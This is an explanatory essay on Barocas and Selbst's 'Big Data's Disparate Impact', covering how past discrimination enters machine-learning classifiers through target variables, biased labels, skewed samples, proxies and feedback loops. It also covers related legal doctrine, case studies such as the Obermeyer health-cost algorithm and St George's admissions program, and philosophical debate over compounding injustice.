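# Big Data's Disparate Impact: how past discrimination enters classification, and which fairness definitions take it into account

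## The essay, its claim and the terms it uses

In their essay *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argue that computer models that learn from past records can disadvantage women, Black people and other groups without anyone intending it, and that American employment law would leave much of the harm without a remedy. They call the technique data mining, the automated search for useful patterns in large collections of records. Most people would now call it machine learning. Their main example is hiring, though lenders and courts use similar models.

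Barocas took his doctorate in media, culture and communication at New York University, then held a research post at a Princeton centre shared by the computer science department and the public policy school. Selbst designed circuits as an electrical engineer before he went to law school. In *Hazarding A Guess*, Barocas (2012) had already spoken to an OECD technology forum about the dangers of mining big data. The two posted a draft of the essay in August 2014 on SSRN, a website where scholars share papers before publication. They then presented its argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explain the technical half of the argument in plain language. The *California Law Review* published the final version of the essay in 2016.

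The draft quickly attracted readers. In October 2014, a post on the data-science blog mathbabe, also titled *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), recommended the draft to readers who wondered whether existing law could cope with unintentional discrimination by models, and gave the short answer that it could not. In a *Jotwell* review that November, James Grimmelmann called the draft "one of the most interesting discussions of algorithmic prediction I have read".

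Barocas and Selbst were arguing against the view, common at the time, that replacing human judgement with data removes human bias. Firms that sold hiring software stood to gain from that view. In *Are Algorithms Better Recruiters Than Humans?* (Today's General Counsel, 2015), Sheeroy Desai of the software firm Gild complains that conventional recruiters were "dismissing tons and tons of qualified people". The article also lists the benefits that proponents expected from automation: speed, lower cost and a more diverse workforce. Grimmelmann sets out a more careful version of the case. Employers cannot see the qualities they care about, so some use race as a crude stand-in; with better information about each applicant, they would have less reason to do so.

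Barocas and Selbst accept much of this. They told the Commission that data mining can give decisions a firmer empirical basis and leave less room for one person's prejudice, and they praised employers who use it for that purpose. But they call it "dangerously naïve" to believe that the improvement comes automatically. A model learns only from its data, and the data come from the workplaces and society whose biases it is supposed to remove. An abstract that Barocas and Selbst (2015) later replaced put this more bluntly: "Big data claims to be neutral. It isn't."

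The essay does not claim that models discriminate more than people do. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* notes that direct comparisons are rare, and that in those that exist the machine often looks less biased than the human, even when it learned from historical data. That finding is compatible with the essay, because a model can be fairer than the manager it replaces and still reproduce some of that manager's discrimination.

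### How a hiring classifier works

Suppose a company wants to fill sales jobs and has files on 1,000 former employees, 800 men and 200 women (the figures are invented). It wants "good employees", but no file has an entry for that, so someone has to choose a measurable outcome to stand for it. The company picks the supervisor's rating at the first annual review and counts the top two grades as good. This outcome is the target variable. Each former employee's value, 1 for good and 0 for not good, is that person's label. The files also contain features, the recorded attributes the company will use to make its predictions: degree, college, previous jobs, and distance from home to the office.

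A learning algorithm uses the 1,000 pairs of features and labels to produce a rule that connects them. This rule is a classifier, a model that sorts new people into categories such as "hire" and "reject". Computer scientists call this supervised learning because the labels give the algorithm the correct answers to learn from.

The mathematics is short. Write *X* for a person's features and *Y* for the label. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook, show in the chapter *Classification* that the rule with the fewest expected errors first computes a score,

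r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with features *x* whose label is positive, and then accepts anyone whose score is above 1/2. If 70 of every 100 past employees with a certain background earned a good rating, a new applicant with that background scores 0.7 and goes through. A company that fears a bad hire more than it regrets a missed good one would put the bar higher than 1/2. In practice hardly any two files match on every feature, so the algorithm has to estimate the score from files that are merely similar.

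A protected group is one that discrimination law defines by a trait such as race, sex or religion. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive. If 480 of the 800 men in the files and 80 of the 200 women have a good rating, the base rates are 60% and 40%. If the features also allow the classifier to tell men from women, even indirectly, an accurate classifier's scores will average 0.6 for the men and 0.4 for the women. A single bar at 1/2 will then usually let through a larger share of men, whatever caused the difference in base rates.

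### Five mechanisms

Barocas and Selbst go through the steps of building a model in order and identify four points where it can unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. They also describe a fifth mechanism, which is deliberate.

1. Target variable: an employer has to turn "good" into something measurable, and among several reasonable definitions some will exclude more members of a protected group than others.
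2. Training data: the past examples may include prejudiced assessments, or too few people from a protected group, and the algorithm has no way of knowing that it should not trust them.
3. Feature selection: the recorded attributes may be too coarse to pick out the able members of a group, as when an employer relies on the reputation of colleges that few of them attended.
4. Proxies: attributes that really do predict performance may follow group membership so closely that selecting on them also sorts people by race or sex.
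5. Masking: an employer who wants to discriminate can exploit any of the other four on purpose, for instance by searching for an innocent-looking feature that stands in for race.

In 2014 masking was the fear that came up most often in public discussion. Barocas and Selbst think masking is technically possible but less pressing than unintentional discrimination. They reason that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a bigoted employer would gain little from an expensive and complicated disguise. This reasoning fits less well with an example from Grimmelmann, in which the employer need not be hiding anything. A data broker slants a database of tenants by race, and an employer's screening software later draws on it. Race then shapes the hiring decisions, and almost nobody could reconstruct how. The argument from expense has also weakened since 2015, because building a predictive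 model now costs far less.

Masking aside, the essay makes a distinction that most of the later debate depends on. Data mining can go "wrong", when a model's predictions about people are wrong in ways that better data or more care would have avoided. It can also go too "right", when the predictions are accurate but groups fare unequally because the world is unequal. In the testimony, Barocas and Selbst call these models "not good enough" and "too good". Skewed samples and coarse features lead to the first kind of model, and proxies lead to the second.

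Barocas and Selbst take their example of a proxy from Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit. Evolv found that the distance between a worker's home and workplace was one of the best predictors. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so a preference for short commutes can easily become a preference for one race. Evolv stopped using distance for that reason, but other firms continued to use it. Distance did predict quitting, and more data would only have confirmed this. Barocas and Selbst admit that they know of no obvious way to decide how strong a feature's correlation with race must be to cause concern, or how useful the feature must be for an employer to keep it anyway.

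This distinction builds on an earlier survey, *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*. In it, Barocas collected complaints about data mining from regulators, journalists and people in the industry, and found that they used "discrimination" for at least three things: hidden intent, avoidable error, and the continuation of inequality without prejudice or error. He thought the first two violate fair procedure. Objecting to the third means asking for a fairer distribution of outcomes, a larger demand that many lawyers doubt discrimination law should meet.

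Choosing a target variable is a decision about what a company values. Data can show how accurately a classifier predicts supervisors' ratings, but no amount of data can settle whether the company should have chosen ratings over sales or length of service. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees an opportunity in this choice, since having to write the goal down can bring out beliefs that an interviewer would have left unspoken.

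### The legal half of the claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination or the explicit use of a protected trait, as when an employer refuses to consider women. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face, such as a minimum height requirement, has an unequal effect on a protected group. It is unlawful if the employer cannot adequately justify the practice.

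When nobody intended to discriminate, disparate impact doctrine offers the people a model rejects a better chance of a successful claim. But an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, which is what data mining is designed to do. Barocas and Selbst therefore conclude that Title VII "would appear to bless its use" unless someone has a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious. They are nearly as doubtful about remedies. When past intentional discrimination has shaped the records, there is often no obvious way to correct them, and the legality of an employer adjusting the results instead is disputed.

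The dispute reflects two views of what discrimination law is for. The anticlassification view is that it exists to stop decisions based on protected traits, while the antisubordination view is that it exists to end the lower standing of the groups that have suffered from such decisions. For most of the history of Title VII, a judge could often avoid choosing between them. A judge has to choose when an employer raises Black applicants' scores to make up for records tainted by past discrimination, because the adjustment bases decisions on race in order to improve Black applicants' standing.

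### Whether a record is true, and whether it is just

The invented sales company had base rates of 60% for men and 40% for women. Supervisors may have underrated women who sold as much as the men, in which case correct ratings would close the gap. Or the supervisors may have rated everyone accurately, but the women sold less because the company had for years given its best territories to men. Checking the labels more carefully would then change nothing, because the injustice lies in how the company assigned territories, which the files may not record. Either history, or a mixture of the two, could have produced the same 1,000 labels, so a learning algorithm trained on them cannot distinguish between these explanations.

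In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a survey that Barocas co-wrote, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call the two problems statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, caused by an unrepresentative sample or faulty measurement. Societal bias is the presence of objectionable social structures in data, even if the data are accurate. They concede that the two overlap. For example, courts use models that treat arrests as a measure of crime, and racist policing distorts that measure, so an injustice causes statistical bias. To separate the two, they imagine that crime could be measured without error. The data would then be statistically unbiased but, in their view, still not neutral, because crime rates reflect social conditions and a society's choices about what to count as a crime. They add that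 societal bias may have no technical solution.

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about where in the decision process to correct for past injustice. According to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), the predictive model should describe the world accurately, including existing injustice, and a separate rule for distributing benefits should then make up for that injustice. In the paper's example, if unemployed women are less likely than men to find work again, an egalitarian needs a model that shows this gap in order to correct it.

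The division of labour is attractive where a public agency uses the forecast to decide who gets extra help, because a low score can bring a woman something she needs. The division also depends on a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker", in the paper's words. In hiring, a low score means she doesn't get the job, and a company that takes the applicants with the highest predicted ratings has no second rule in which to make the correction.

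## How past discrimination enters labels and samples

The sales company in the invented example has to define a good employee before it can train a classifier on its 1,000 files. It used the supervisor's rating at the first annual review, but it could have used length of service, since replacing a salesperson is expensive. Suppose it had defined a good employee as one who stayed at least two years, and that 440 of the 800 men and 130 of the 200 women did so. The base rates would then be 55% for men and 65% for women, compared with 60% and 40% under the ratings. If the classifier can infer gender from the features, this change alone can turn it from one that usually scores men higher into one that usually scores women higher.

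Both definitions are reasonable. The 2014 draft of the essay mentions higher sales, shorter production time and longer tenure as possible meanings of "good". An employer who wants a broader measure can use annual reviews, but inherits any inconsistency in them. Tenure has drawbacks too. Kenexa, an assessment firm that IBM bought in 2012, marked down applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs if they had a long commute, the feature that Evolv had dropped. An employment-testing blog that annotated the draft objected that low-income workers, many of them Black or Hispanic, often cannot afford to live near such jobs. Switching from ratings to tenure could therefore raise women's scores in one workplace and lower Black applicants' scores in another.

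To test accuracy, the company would compare each classifier's predictions with the outcome it had already picked as the target variable. Both classifiers could do well, because the test doesn't evaluate the choice of target.

### Health spending as a stand-in for need

The best-measured case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and they use commercial software to find the patients who need this most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had its input data, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination outside researchers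 rarely get.

The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who could consider them for it.

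The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

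The gap arose because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference averaged $1,801 a year, so a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate Black patients' illness. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that often come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to poor relations between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

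To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically put forward for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation equalises illness, but equally ill patients may not benefit equally from the programme.

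They then trained three new models in the same way, on a random two-thirds of the data, and changed only the label. They tested all three on the remaining third.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs that came from its top 3% of patients | Black patients among that top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
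| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these labels as a measure of who might benefit, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model trained on illness was worse at identifying expensive patients, which is a defect only if the programme is meant to identify them.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black. This suggests that human review shouldn't be relied on to catch a bad label, although doctors also faced eligibility rules that the simulations left out.

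According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with illness, which removed most of the bias by one measure. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and calls the underlying fault "label bias". Spending was used as a proxy for medical need, but equally sick patients differed in spending by race.

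A hospital may be able to find such a fault before it builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* examines the same three labels in a sample of 1,024 patients, which was balanced by race and made up 3% of the available data. It reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased label from a sample of this size. The method can choose a better label only if one has been recorded, and a company that has recorded only supervisors' ratings has no alternative to compare them with.

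### Labels that copy a biased judgement

Unlike the hospital's cost records, which were correct, some labels are wrong about the quality they are supposed to measure. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who rates disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better. A model trained on those ratings learns to predict worse performance for workers with the same characteristics. Past hiring decisions can cause the same problem. If a firm has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may keep rejecting them.

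*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its own past decisions in the 1970s. The school had 150 places a year and about 12 applicants for each, and it interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, analysed how the selection panel graded application forms and wrote a program to do the same job. He wanted to save work, and the school also hoped for more consistent grading. By 1979, after several changes, the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program was making all the initial selections.

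The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It then lowered the chances of an interview for women and people from racial minorities, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers at the school, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

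Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias "already in the system". The school took the high correlation as evidence that the program worked, but it also meant that the program had copied the panel's prejudice along with its legitimate preferences. The school's intake did little to reveal the bias either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Nobody could tell whether 12% was low without knowing the proportion among applicants, so the Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form.

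Some later accounts present St George's as an early case of machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), for example, describes the old admission files as training data from which the program learned which characteristics went with admission. In the 1988 account, a person did that analysis and wrote the program. A colleague could therefore have found the fault by reading Franglen's program and seeing that it used race, though few did. The same preference can be harder to find in a learned model, where it can be spread over hundreds of features and not appear in any single line.

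### Why a biased model passes its test

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, meaning files they set aside before training. This detects models that have memorised their examples and cannot handle new ones, but not biased labels, because the same supervisors rated the people in both sets of files.

Suppose that 120 of the 200 women in the sales company's files were good at the job, but supervisors gave only 80 of them a good rating. All the men's ratings were fair. A biased classifier that reproduced every rating, including the 40 unfair ones, would have 100% accuracy against the labels. A classifier that identified everyone's real performance would disagree with those 40 labels, which would lower its measured accuracy to 96%. A company that picks the model with the higher measured accuracy will pick the biased one. Testing on a random third of the files, or adding another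 10,000 files from the same supervisors, would give much the same result.

Barocas notes in lecture slides that models trained on tainted examples look good under standard evaluation. He adds that removing the taint involves the hard task of working out what an objective assessment would have been, or how a person would have performed if nobody had discriminated against them. Methods for repairing labels have to make assumptions about these unobserved facts.

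A second source of evidence can help, as it did in the hospital study. The sales company could compare ratings with sales figures and look for women who sold as much as the men but received lower ratings. This comparison would be misleading if the men had received better territories, because the women's lower sales would then seem to justify their lower ratings.

### Learning from the people who use a platform

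Prejudice can also reach a model through users' clicks and messages. The draft of *Big Data's Disparate Impact* describes a study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for Black-sounding names more often brought up advertisements for arrest records. The advertisers had not targeted those names. Google favoured advertisements that users were likely to click on, and Sweeney suggested that its system had learned from users' prejudices.

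Barocas and Selbst thought Talent Match, a LinkedIn feature that recommended candidates to employers, could learn employers' prejudice. If it learned from the interest that employers had shown in earlier candidates, and employers tended to pass over Black candidates, it might recommend fewer of them. Employers would then see fewer Black candidates to choose from. A system that had learned to cater to employers' prejudice would do well on a test that compared its recommendations with their later choices. Barocas and Selbst had no evidence that Talent Match behaved this way.

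LinkedIn did later find a bias with a different origin in its matching algorithms. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), the algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or respond to a recruiter. Men tend to pursue new openings more aggressively, so the system referred more men than women. LinkedIn built another AI program to counteract the effect.

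*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) examined the tool recruiters use to search for candidates. According to LinkedIn's publications, the tool first retrieves candidates who match the search, then ranks them by a score that combines their estimated qualification with their estimated willingness to respond. As of 2019, LinkedIn also adjusted the final ranking for representation. If a share *p* of the retrieved candidates belonged to some group, the first *k* places had to contain *pk* members of that group, rounded up or down. For example, if 30% of the retrieved candidates were women, the first ten places would include three women.

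The adjustment uses only the candidates retrieved in the first stage, not everyone on the platform. If that stage finds too few qualified women, perhaps because they describe their skills differently, the second stage preserves the shortage.

Behzad and colleagues ran identical searches for a range of occupations on five consecutive days and estimated candidates' gender and race from outside data. Minority groups were under-represented in the early ranks of many searches, and gender disparities appeared within the first 100 places, which fill four pages of results. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day, which matters because a candidate who stays near the top for several days has more chances to be noticed. Because the researchers worked from outside the company with imperfect estimates of race and gender, they could measure unequal exposure in a deployed system but not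 how much of it comes from recruiters' past behaviour.

### Who the records leave out

Even perfect labels are of limited use if the sample is skewed. Street Bump, an app for drivers in Boston, used their phones' motion sensors to detect potholes and report them to the city. A draft of "Big Data's Disparate Impact" discusses a warning by the researcher Kate Crawford that poorer neighbourhoods have fewer smartphones and so would send fewer reports. A city that used the app to decide which roads to repair would neglect the streets in those neighbourhoods. Checking the reports for accuracy would not help, since every reported pothole could be real.

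Employers' records have similar gaps. The blog that annotated the draft describes an employer under federal investigation that used a hiring test from Kronos, an assessment company. Kronos had designed the test around a pool of the employer's existing workers. According to the blog, people with mental disabilities were severely under-represented in that pool, as they are in the workforce generally. It cites surveys in which only 10–15% of people receiving community treatment for serious mental illness had competitive jobs. The pool therefore gave Kronos little data on how such people succeed at work.

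A small sample does the most damage when different things predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm whose few successful older workers have different credentials and backgrounds from its many successful younger ones. The algorithm will mostly learn what the successful younger workers have in common. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If a classifier is right about 90% of the 800 men in the sales company's files and only 60% of the 200 women, its accuracy is still 84%. Reporting accuracy separately for women would expose the problem, although the estimate would have a wide margin of error with only 200 files, or a third of that number if it uses only files held out for testing.

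Too much attention to a group can also distort the records. Imagine two teams of warehouse workers who make mistakes equally often. A suspicious manager checks half of one team's orders and a tenth of the other's. The files will show five times as many mistakes for the first team. An auditor who verifies the entries will find nothing wrong, because the missing mistakes are in orders that nobody checked.

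### Outcomes that nobody observed

The sales company has ratings only for people it hired, so rejected applicants have no label. Similarly, a bank never learns whether someone would have repaid a loan it refused. Suppose the company used to hire men without degrees but almost never women without them. Its files then contain hardly any evidence about how well such women sell. When another such woman applies, the algorithm has to score her by extrapolating from men without degrees or women with them.

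Held-out files have the same gap, so the test measures accuracy among the kind of people the company used to accept. Later experience corrects only some of the errors, because performance reviews reveal bad hires but the company doesn't see how well the applicants it rejected would have done. To find out, it would have to hire some applicants whom the classifier would reject.

Past discrimination can also skew records in favor of the group it harmed. If women had to be better than men to get hired, the women in the files may have excellent ratings, and a model may overestimate female applicants in general. An analyst therefore can't tell how a company's data are skewed just from knowing that it discriminated.

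### Features too coarse for one group

In redlining, American lenders refused mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black, so households with very different finances got the same answer. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), another set of slides by Barocas, uses redlining as an example of features that fail to pick out relevant differences within a group. According to the slides, this can happen as an "artifact of statistical reasoning", without prejudice or a skewed sample.

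A lender that knows only each applicant's postcode might accept anyone with at least an even chance of repaying. In one postcode, 45 of 100 applicants would repay, and in another, 70 of 100 would. The lender therefore rejects everyone in the first postcode, including the 45 who would repay, and accepts everyone in the second. Its scores of 0.45 and 0.7 are correct averages, so they would pass a test that compares them with repayment rates. Comparing errors by postcode would reveal that the lender rejects reliable borrowers only in the first, but its files would still contain nothing to distinguish the 45 applicants there who would repay from the 55 who would not.

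Employers can often get better information about workers if they pay for it. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that some companies had used new public sources of data to find skilled workers whom others overlooked, and that these tools had helped make workforces more diverse. But a college's reputation costs nothing to look up, so an employer may keep relying on it. The 2016 slides raise a moral objection to this practice: past treatment helps explain why accurate information about disadvantaged people costs more, and anyone who defends the cheaper method has to justify ignoring that history.

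### When decisions produce the next data set

Companies and public agencies retrain their models on new records, whose contents depend partly on the previous model's decisions. This problem is acute in policing. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2018) notes that vendors sell predictive software to police departments as a cheaper way to do policing. The 2016 slides include a classroom exercise about a fictional city, Old York, whose police train a model on ten years of arrest records and then send more officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime.

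The exercise has no figures, so this simple simulation of the loop uses invented ones. Old York has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. Each of the city's 100 officers makes four arrests a year, whichever district they patrol. For historical reasons, 60 officers patrol North and 40 patrol South, so the police make 240 arrests in North and 160 in South. A model trained on these arrests estimates that 60% of the city's crime occurs in North.

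If the department assigns officers in proportion to the predictions, it will send 60 to North again and make the same 240 arrests there. Collecting more years of data this way will never correct the original imbalance. If the department instead moves ten more officers each year to the district with more arrests, the totals become 280 and 120, then 320 and 80. After two moves, North has four times as many arrests as South, although both have the same amount of crime. The model would still do well on the standard test each year, because it predicts more arrests in North and the police then make them.

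Data that do not depend on patrols can weaken the loop. Suppose residents of each district report 200 crimes a year, and the department trains its model on arrests and reports together. If it assigns officers in proportion to the predictions, North's share falls from 60% to 55%, then to 52.5%, and approaches half. This works only if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. If South's residents report only 100 crimes, North's share rises from 60% towards two-thirds.

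## When accurate data record an unjust past

A company with enough money and patience could fix many of the problems with its labels and samples, and could delete the column that records each applicant's sex. The hardest case in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* is a company that has done both and still hires fewer women, because the traits that predict success are less common among them.

The essay's example is an employer who tries to predict how long applicants will stay in the job, and hires fewer women as a result. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to an engineering firm, which counts anyone who stays two years as a good employee. (The figures are invented, and the pattern is the reverse of the sales company's, where women stayed longer.) The firm's past files contain one strong predictor of staying, five years of unbroken full-time work before applying. Among both men and women, 80% of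 people with this record stay two years, compared with 30% of everyone else. But 300 of the male applicants have this record and only 100 of the women do, mainly because more of the women stopped work or cut their hours to look after children.

A classifier trained on these files gives a score of 0.8 to applicants with an unbroken work record and 0.3 to the others. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Adding each applicant's sex as an input would not change any score, since a man and a woman with the same work record are equally likely to stay.

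### Redundant encodings

The work record predicts who will stay, and it is also correlated with sex. Of the 600 applicants with gaps in their record, 400 are women. Computer scientists call it a redundant encoding when other features still reveal group membership after the group variable is removed.

One feature seldom reveals much, but several weak clues together can. If 70% of women and 30% of men have each of five features that are otherwise unrelated to one another, an applicant with one of them has a 70% chance of being a woman. The chance is 93% with three and 99% with all five. Real files can contain hundreds of features, so an analyst who deletes the obvious clues will usually leave enough others to reveal an applicant's sex. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, warn that removing the most intuitive proxies will lead a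 model to use less intuitive ones. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, agrees that blocking information about protected groups rarely protects them, and proposes altering the training data instead.

The firm could go further and delete every feature correlated with sex, but its predictions would be less accurate. With the work record, the classifier is right about 740 of the 1,000 applicants. Without it, and with no other features to use, every applicant scores 0.5 and the firm can predict no better than chance.

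Deleting the work record alone could be even worse for women. Suppose the remaining features reveal an applicant's sex but nothing more about who will stay. The classifier would then score every man 0.6 and every woman 0.4, the groups' base rates, and would accept all the men and none of the women. It would reject even the 100 women with unbroken records, 80 of whom would have stayed, because only the deleted feature distinguished them from other women. This is partly why Barocas and Selbst could offer no rule for when a useful feature is too closely correlated with a protected trait.

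### What better accuracy would change

The firm's classifier is what Barocas and Selbst call a "too good" model. They infer that groups hold relevant traits at different rates because group membership affected who could acquire those traits. A better model will therefore only describe the inequality more precisely.

At the engineering firm, a perfect forecast would accept the 300 men and 200 women who would in fact stay, or 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The gap in acceptance rates would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20, and more data could not reduce it further.

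In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), the Harvard law professor Benjamin Eidelson argues that people who have had worse opportunities will perform worse on average, unless the disadvantage did them no harm, so an algorithm that predicted otherwise would be distorted. He adds that imperfect prediction usually widens the gap, because able people from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other high performers, which makes their success harder to predict. At the engineering firm, for example, 120 of the 200 women who would stay lack an unbroken record, compared with 60 of the 300 men who would stay.

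Accurate data can carry past injustice into a selection even when the selector isn't prejudiced. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives its warriors the best food, housing and standing. Everyone competes for the role at sixteen, and an algorithm picks the winners using only features that matter in battle. Warriors' children win far more often because they have eaten better and trained with their parents, so the algorithm may well be choosing the best fighters. The paper also draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who argues that talent, effort and opportunity build on one another throughout a life. If he is right, no feature available to a company measures only what an applicant has earned.

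Some women may have left the engineering firm within two years because its managers passed them over for promotion. If so, the firm would be counting the results of its own conduct against women who applied later.

### Hellman's argument from compounding injustice

Many people would say that the firm in that last case does something wrong. It is less clear whether an employer does wrong if it had no part in the original injustice and only uses an accurate prediction. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that such an employer also has a moral reason not to use the prediction. She is mainly concerned with what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias, which she expects to matter more as data collection improves.

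Hellman had already defended the idea outside computing. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) revives the reasoning of a 1969 appeals court decision, *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*. The court stopped the use of a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. A seniority list can be accurate and still disadvantage workers because they were once unable to get certain jobs.

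Her main example in the later paper is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Women in Amy's position are more likely than others to die in the coming year, even after they leave the abuser, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more. The argument against doing so has five premises:

1. Amy has suffered an injustice, and it has raised her risk of dying.
2. The insurer takes that injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason to charge her more.
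3. The higher price makes her worse off, so the abuse now costs her money too.
4. Someone who uses an injustice in this way and also adds to its harm compounds it, and bears some responsibility for the additional harm.
5. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.

The insurer therefore has a reason not to charge Amy more, which it must weigh against its reasons for accurate pricing. Hellman rests the fifth premise largely on an intuition she hopes her readers share, that the insurer should at least pause before making Amy pay for what someone else did to her.

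The argument covers ordinary hiring only if its second premise is read broadly. Amy's insurer uses the abuse itself as a reason. Hellman's next example is Aliyah, who lacks skills that employers want because her school received an unjustly small share of public money. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills may know nothing about her school. Hellman still counts this as compounding the injustice, because the employer chooses and weights its criteria knowing that some applicants lack skills because their schools were unjustly underfunded.

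In a third example, employers have discriminated against Darnell because he is Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender knows that judging borrowers by income excludes many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to look for other predictors and finds credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination can affect these too. Low pay can damage a credit record and make a man less likely to marry, and the stress of discrimination can damage health.

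Hellman wants lenders to keep searching for traits that predict repayment, but to tell the algorithm explicitly to look for ones with less effect on disadvantaged groups. If this instruction greatly reduces accuracy, she takes the loss as a sign that the original model risked compounding a good deal of injustice.

A lender can rarely prove why a group earns less or borrows on worse terms. Hellman thinks good grounds for suspecting injustice are enough to give the lender a reason not to compound it, and that the strength of this reason depends partly on how likely the suspicion is to be true. She leaves open whether there is a similar reason not to compound misfortune. Her example is Brett, a parole candidate whose father and brother are both in prison. Crime in his family may predict that he will reoffend, even if nobody has wronged him.

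### The objection that this condemns too much

Almost every useful criterion reflects some past injustice. Grades, savings and health all depend on how other people and institutions have treated someone, so a strict ban on compounding injustice would leave employers and lenders with few criteria to use.

Hellman avoids this result by treating compounding as a reason that others can outweigh. For instance, a person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner became abusive after suffering abuse himself. She thinks the reason is strong enough to stop insurers from charging Amy more, although a law might be needed to keep insurers who comply from losing customers to those who don't. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the reason may change the outcome only for applicants who fall just short. That limit is sensible for someone comparing two candidates, but it is less helpful to the designer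 of a classifier for 10,000 applicants, who would find the same reason in nearly every file and would have to give it a numerical weight.

Eidelson doubts that the reason exists in most of these cases. He imagines a state that uses a personality test for violent tendencies to decide on early release. One prisoner scores badly because child abuse changed his personality. The state takes no interest in where violent tendencies come from, and would care about them just as much if child abuse had never existed. In Eidelson's view, the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his circumstances and equally dangerous.

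Eidelson explains the discomfort about Amy in other ways. She is already badly off through no fault of her own, which is a reason not to burden her further, whatever the cause. An insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable also seems to accept the abuse. Eidelson sees no separate wrong beyond these concerns. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, likewise argues that other principles can account for the intuitions Hellman relies on. Hellman has replied to Eidelson that their intuitions may simply differ at this point in the argument.

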